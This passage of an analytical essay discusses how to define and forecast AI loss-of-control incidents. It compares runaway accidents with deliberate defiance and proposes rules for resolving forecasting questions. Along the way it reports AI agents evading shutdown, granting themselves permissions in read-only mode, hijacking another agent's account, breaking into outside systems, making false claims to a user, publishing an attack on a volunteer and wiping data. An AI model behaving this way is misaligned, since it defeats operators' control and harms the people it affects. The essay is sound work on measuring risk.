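| Coding agent that wiped a database | NO: too little damage | Unclear: it may have lost track of its orders | Unclear | 2025, if it counts |
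| Grok 4 in Palisade's shutdown tests | NO: no harm | Probably YES, if tests count | Same as defiance | 2025 |
| Yue's inbox | NO: too little damage | NO, on the available evidence | NO | None |
| Hugging Face break-in | NO: almost certainly too little damage | Probably YES | Probably YES | July 2026 |
| OpenAI's September agent | NO: no reported damage | Unclear | Unclear | 20 September 2026, if it counts |

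Leaving aside the unclear cases, the runaway question would have resolved in 2012. The defiance question would have resolved in 2025, or in July 2026 if it excluded tests designed to provoke the behaviour. A combined question resolves on the earlier date, which here is 2012.

Small changes to the rules can move these dates by years. With a threshold of $1 billion or 100 deaths, Knight no longer counts and the runaway date moves to 2018. If the system also had to use machine learning, MCAS wouldn't count either, so the runaway question would still be open and defiance would have come first.

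The incidents of summer 2026 also show how much a classification depends on who makes it. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* places the incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face, Anthropic and UK AISI at Level 2 on the institute's loss-of-control scale. IST based this rating on behaviour such as deception and acquiring resources without authorisation, so it is closer to the defiance criterion. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the EU's institutions, mentions three Anthropic incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to several organisations' production systems. A judge would need to see the models' instructions and reasoning to rule on those incidents.

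### From event rates to dates

A forecaster who has an event rate in mind, meaning an expected number of qualifying events per year, can turn it into a probability. The formula is the one applied earlier to the Metaculus forecasts, for independent events at a constant rate:

P = 1 − exp(−rate × years)

Suppose runaway events happen at a rate of 0.10 a year, defiance events happen at a rate of 0.03 a year, and no event meets both criteria. These rates are invented. The chance of a runaway event on any given day is 0.10/365, so the chance of five years without one is (1 − 0.10/365)¹⁸²⁵, which is almost exactly exp(−0.5), or 61%. The chance of at least one is therefore 39%.

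| Question | Events per year | Chance within five years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway | 0.10 | 39% | 6.9 years |
| Defiance | 0.03 | 14% | 23 years |
| Combined | 0.13 | 48% | 5.3 years |

The median wait is the time it takes for the probability to reach 50%, which is 0.693 divided by the rate. If the wait starts on 1 January 2027, the median dates are late 2033 for a runaway event, early 2050 for defiance and spring 2032 for the combined question. The same forecaster could give both 2032 and 2050, so the gap between those dates need not reflect disagreement about how fast AI is advancing.

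Three in every 13 expected events are acts of defiance, so if the combined question resolves YES, there is a 23% chance that defiance is the reason. The chance that defiance happens at some point in the five years, given a combined YES, is higher, at about 29%, because defiance could also occur after a runaway accident has already closed the question.

Real events are unlikely to be independent. Thousands of companies may use the same model, so one fault could cause several accidents in a week. When events cluster like this, the chance of at least one event is lower than the formula gives for the same average rate.

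### When judges get the cause wrong

Suppose judges mistake one runaway event in five for defiance. This adds 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02 false cases a year to the 0.03 real ones, so two in five YES results on the defiance question are wrong. The five-year probability of a YES rises from 14% to 22%, and the median wait falls from 23 years to 14.

The mistake doesn't affect the combined question, because both kinds of event count. It doesn't affect the runaway question either, because its answer doesn't depend on the cause.

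Judges may also miss real defiance. If they miss half of it and still mistake one runaway event in five for defiance, the apparent rate is 0.015 + 0.02 = 0.035 a year, and the five-year probability is 16%. That is close to the true 14%, so the forecasts would look well calibrated, but 57% of the YES results would be wrong.

At these rates, judges could misjudge no more than about one runaway event in 30 for at least nine in ten YES results to be correct. It is hard to say whether real judges are that accurate. In *Scheming in the wild* (2026), two experts independently scored 52 social media posts for evidence of AI scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. Their agreement was 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. This is quite good, but it isn't an error rate, since both experts could agree and be wrong. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026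 Update* (2026) describes a similar comparison between expert reviewers and eight language models, which MIT ran because its tracker relies on automatic classification.

### More deployment and higher thresholds

Event rates are unlikely to stay constant as more organisations use AI. CSET attributes the recent surge in harmful AI incidents to wider deployment and use. If both invented rates doubled every year, the expected number of runaway events over five years would be 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.8 + 1.6 = 3.1 instead of 0.5. The five-year probabilities would rise to 96% for a runaway event, 61% for defiance and 98% for the combined question.

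The median waits would fall to about 3.0, 4.5 and 2.6 years, and the gap between the runaway and defiance dates would shrink from 16 years to a year and a half. A forecaster who expects very fast growth can say that the choice of criterion hardly affects the date, but it still affects what a YES means. The chance that defiance caused a combined YES remains 23% as long as both rates grow equally fast.

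Runaway automation and goal-directed defiance may not grow equally fast. Better engineering could make runaway accidents rarer per system while more capable agents find more ways around their limits. Or developers could train models to obey stop orders reliably while companies connect them to more power grids and payment systems.

Raising the damage threshold lowers the rates, but not necessarily by the same proportion. Suppose only one runaway event in five causes $1 billion of damage. With that threshold, the runaway rate is 0.02 a year, or a 10% chance over five years. Defiance without a threshold stays at 14%, so it becomes the more likely of the two and accounts for 60% of combined YES results.

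If the $1 billion threshold applies to defiance too, and only one act of defiance in 30 does that much damage, the five-year probability of defiance that counts is 0.5%. Most disobedience falls below the threshold, so this low probability does not mean that AI systems rarely disobey.

Mistakes about the cause also matter more at this level. If judges still mistake one runaway event in five for defiance, there are on average 0.004 false cases a year and 0.001 real ones, so four in five YES resolutions are wrong.

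Nobody has good data on how quickly rates fall as the threshold rises. Metaculus forecasts of 80% and 40% for the two malfunction questions imply that nearly a third of the accidents that meet the lower threshold would also meet the higher one. That share seems large for a threshold that requires at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage.

### The LEAP forecasts

The largest recent set of expert forecasts on AI accidents comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveyed experts, superforecasters and members of the public between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute asked how likely it was that, by the end of 2050, AI would drive an event that kills 50 or more people or does $100 billion of damage. The median was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

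By the formula above, 62% over about 24.6 years corresponds to 0.039 events a year, and 70% to 0.049. The panel's experts and superforecasters both estimated that, if the event happened at all, there was a 25% chance it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance it would come by 2035. Multiplying the experts' medians gives an overall chance of roughly 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035, though medians don't combine exactly.

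A constant rate of 0.039 a year would also give about 31% by the end of 2035, so the experts' forecasts imply about the same yearly risk before and after 2035. That is a little surprising if they expect companies to use far more AI in the 2040s, but they may expect safeguards to improve at about the same pace.

The question's death threshold is also easier to reach than its dollar threshold. A single plane crash could kill 50 people, while $100 billion is more than 200 times what Knight lost. Most qualifying events would probably qualify because of the deaths they cause.

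None of these numbers is a probability of loss of control under either criterion. The causes the panel expected most often were infrastructure errors and cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. Transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked lower. A cyberattack in which the AI does exactly what the attacker wants meets neither criterion, and the institute does not list defiance as a cause.

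To get from 62% to a forecast for each criterion, we would need to know what share of the events would meet it. If, for illustration, 40% were runaway accidents, 5% were acts of defiance and the rest were neither, the probabilities by 2050 would be about 32% for a runaway accident and 5% for defiance.

The assumed pace of AI progress also made a large difference to the panel's forecasts. For a much worse event, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, the median expert gave 1% by 2050 if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. To measure the effect of the criterion, a question writer should therefore ask for forecasts under each criterion with the same assumption about progress.

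### What the Loss of Control Observatory counts

Real incident counts could replace invented rates if their counting rules matched one of the criteria. The best-known count comes from the Loss of Control Observatory. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience runs it with funding from UK AISI, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). The observatory looks for incidents that users report on the social network X. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports that it logged more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost double June's number, and more than 1,600 in 2026.

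OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) describes the July incidents as cases in which AI systems escaped user control, lied, ignored instructions or acted harmfully. That sounds broad enough to include an accident like Knight's, but *Scheming in the wild* sets out narrower inclusion rules for the prototype.

The prototype collected about 3.4 million posts between October 2025 and March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and had an image or a link to a chat. A language model discarded almost 95% of them, and a more capable model scored the rest from 0 to 9. A score of at least 5 required clear evidence, in a transcript or screenshot, of behaviour that looked misaligned or covert and for which mundane explanations were less plausible. When in doubt, the model had to "default to mundane error". This left 895 posts,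 which the researchers reduced to 698 incidents by merging duplicates and removing experiments.

These rules are closest to the defiance criterion. They require no minimum harm and no attempt to stop the system, and they exclude mundane errors. Knight's router would score 1 out of 9, the score for a clear mundane error.

Several incidents fit the defiance criterion well. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running in read-only mode, noted the restriction in its reasoning, then gave itself more permissions and wrote a file anyway. Another agent lost access to the chat service Discord, so it took over a second agent's account and kept posting.

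But the rules also count behaviour that breaks no instruction. Over several months, xAI's Grok told a user about review queues and ticket numbers that didn't exist. These misleading claims count as an incident because covert or misaligned behaviour is enough under the rules. A judge applying the defiance criterion would ask which order or limit Grok had broken.

Some misclassifications probably also get through, even though the system was designed to be cautious about errors. Yue's inbox is a small example. It is listed as a case of an agent "explicitly ignoring" her commands to stop, although nobody has shown that the agent received those commands in time. The researchers found 112 posts about it, which they merged into one incident.

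*Scheming in the wild* also reports that the more severe harms were the hardest to attribute to scheming. Google's coding tool Antigravity wiped a user's entire drive after misunderstanding a request to clear a cache. An AI tool at Amazon's cloud business deleted and recreated an environment, causing a 13-hour outage. Poor understanding of the task could explain both. If this pattern holds for larger accidents, most candidates for a defiance question with a high harm threshold will be false, as in the calculation where four in five results were wrong.

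### Reading the July surge

July's number looks less dramatic beside the earlier data. *Scheming in the wild* counted 65 incidents in the month from 12 October 2025 and 319 in the 32 days from 9 February 2026. June's number must have been a little over 150, about half the February total. If the Observatory kept the same method, July's increase was at least partly a return to the winter level, although news reports called it a record.

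The counts also depend on how many people use AI agents and how many of them post about problems. Between the first and last months of the prototype's data, the number of incidents grew by a factor of 4.9, while the number of posts with a negative reaction to AI grew by a factor of 1.3. This suggests that general unhappiness with AI doesn't explain the increase in incidents. But the researchers had no data on how many interactions went well, so the increase doesn't show that models became more likely to misbehave.

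The main problem for a forecasting question is that these incidents are too common. At 300 a month, a question asking whether at least one would happen would resolve YES on its first day. A question writer could instead ask about the monthly total or require a higher score. Only one of the 698 incidents scored 8, and none scored 9. In the one that scored 8, an agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer who had rejected the code it offered to a software project.

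A higher score doesn't guarantee defiance, though. The agent behaved manipulatively and its owner hadn't asked it to, but a strict judge would still want to know whether an instruction or limit forbade the behaviour.

Other collections give very different totals. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Most come from METR's own tests and from Anthropic's reports on its models, and METR excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) counts 148 incidents added to the AI Incident Database between May and July 2026, about 49 a month, but that database covers many other kinds of AI harm. None of these collections counts runaway events. Such a count would need to record when somebody tried to stop the system and how much harm occurred before they succeeded.

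### Keeping the causes apart

RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* recommends that governments and AI developers agree on a clear, shared definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. A shared definition would stop people from using one phrase for different events, but only if it distinguished runaway automation from goal-directed defiance.

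The simplest remedy is to ask two questions with the same deadline and harm threshold, one for each criterion. Any difference between the forecasts then comes from the criterion. An event that meets both criteria should resolve both questions YES.

MIT FutureTech has already asked about several kinds of AI risk on one scale. It had experts divide 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each of 24 risks between 2025 and 2030. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic harm, such as a million deaths or $100 billion of damage.

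If those 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%. The LEAP experts' forecasts imply only about 16% by 2031, for an event that could involve as few as 50 deaths. Some of this gap may arise because the panels differ, the 24 risks overlap, and MIT's definition also includes intangible harms such as the collapse of democratic norms. But people also tend to give higher total probabilities when they consider causes one at a time, so a question writer should also ask for the combined probability and check that it is no higher than the sum of the two separate probabilities and no lower than either of them.

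Another remedy is to keep one combined question and have the judge record the cause when it resolves. This takes little extra work, and several existing schemes could serve as models. METR gives each incident separate scores for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides manageable events into accidental ones, which need automatic circuit breakers, and adversarial ones, which need a response that escalates in steps. Recording the cause would therefore help responders as well as forecasters.

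A multiple-choice question would give a forecast of the cause in advance, unlike a label that the judge adds afterwards. With the invented rates, a forecaster would give 52% to no event within five years, 37% to a runaway event coming first and 11% to defiance coming first. The 11% is lower than the 14% for defiance alone because a runaway event would sometimes come first and close the question.

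Panels can reduce mistakes about the cause. At the AI Incident Database, two annotators independently classify each incident under CSET's scheme, and others then review their work. The database's *CSETv1_Annotator-3* page still warns that mistakes happen. If three judges each had an independent one-in-five chance of mistaking a runaway event for defiance, a majority would make that mistake about one time in ten. The share of wrong YES results would fall from 40% to 26%, assuming the panel recognised all real defiance. The improvement would be smaller in practice, because all three judges would probably rely on the same company's account.

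The panel also needs a stated standard of proof, because the standard changes the probability. Suppose a strict panel mistakes one runaway event in 50 for defiance but misses half of the real cases of defiance. Only 12% of its YES results are wrong, but the five-year probability of a YES is 8%, compared with 22% when judges mistake one runaway event in five for defiance. The AI systems behave the same way in both cases, so forecasters can't give a sensible answer without knowing which standard the panel will use.

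Finally, the defiance question needs a default for events whose cause remains unknown. The runaway question doesn't, since it counts qualifying events whatever the cause. NO is the better default, because the defiance question is meant to provide evidence about AI motives and an unexplained accident provides very little. But a company could then keep the answer at NO by withholding its logs, so the panel should publish a list of unexplained events to show readers when a NO may be due to missing evidence.

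### A pair of questions

A pair that uses these remedies could look like this.

Question A, for the runaway criterion: *Will an AI system cause at least $100 million of damage or 10 deaths before people manage to stop it, in an event that begins between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2031?*

Question B, for the defiance criterion: *Will an AI system cause at least $100 million of damage or 10 deaths by acting against an instruction or limit in pursuit of a goal, in an event that begins between the same dates?*

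The following rules would apply to both:

1. The system must contain a machine-learning model whose own output or action contributed to the harm.
2. Damage means direct financial loss, in 2026 dollars, from what the system did before it stopped. A loss counts in full even if somebody else gained the money.
3. Careless supervision does not disqualify an event. An event doesn't count if the person directing the system wanted the harm.
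4. Three named judges decide by majority, using evidence published by 31 December 2033.
5. For every event that reaches the harm threshold, the judges publish whether it met A, B, both or neither, and whether its cause is known.

Question A resolves YES if the operators did not intend the behaviour, someone tried to stop it, and the system's actions before the attempt succeeded caused the required harm. The judges need only find this more likely than not.

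Question B resolves YES if the judges consider it at least 75% likely that the system had registered an instruction or limit and acted against it for a goal. They may infer the goal from a plan the system wrote before acting, or from two different attempts to get past an obstacle. If the cause is still unknown when the evidence period ends, B resolves NO.

Both questions allow two extra years for evidence because regulators work slowly, as the SEC did after Knight's accident. The earlier example of an AI trading agent that loses $1.5 billion because it misreads a setting would resolve A YES and B NO. If an agent ignored a stop order it had clearly received, worked around two attempts to block it and destroyed hospital records, causing 10 deaths, both questions would resolve YES.

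Both questions would resolve NO on the Hugging Face break-in, because the damage was almost certainly below the shared threshold. This is a serious gap, since the break-in is the best example so far of agents knowingly going past a limit outside a test of obedience. Lowering the threshold to $1 million might include it, but many ordinary software accidents would then also count under question A.

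A third question could cover such cases: *In how many separate incidents during 2027 will an AI system take control of another organisation's computer by knowingly acting against an instruction or limit?* It would use B's rules without the harm threshold. Asking for a number keeps the question useful even if the first incident happens in January.
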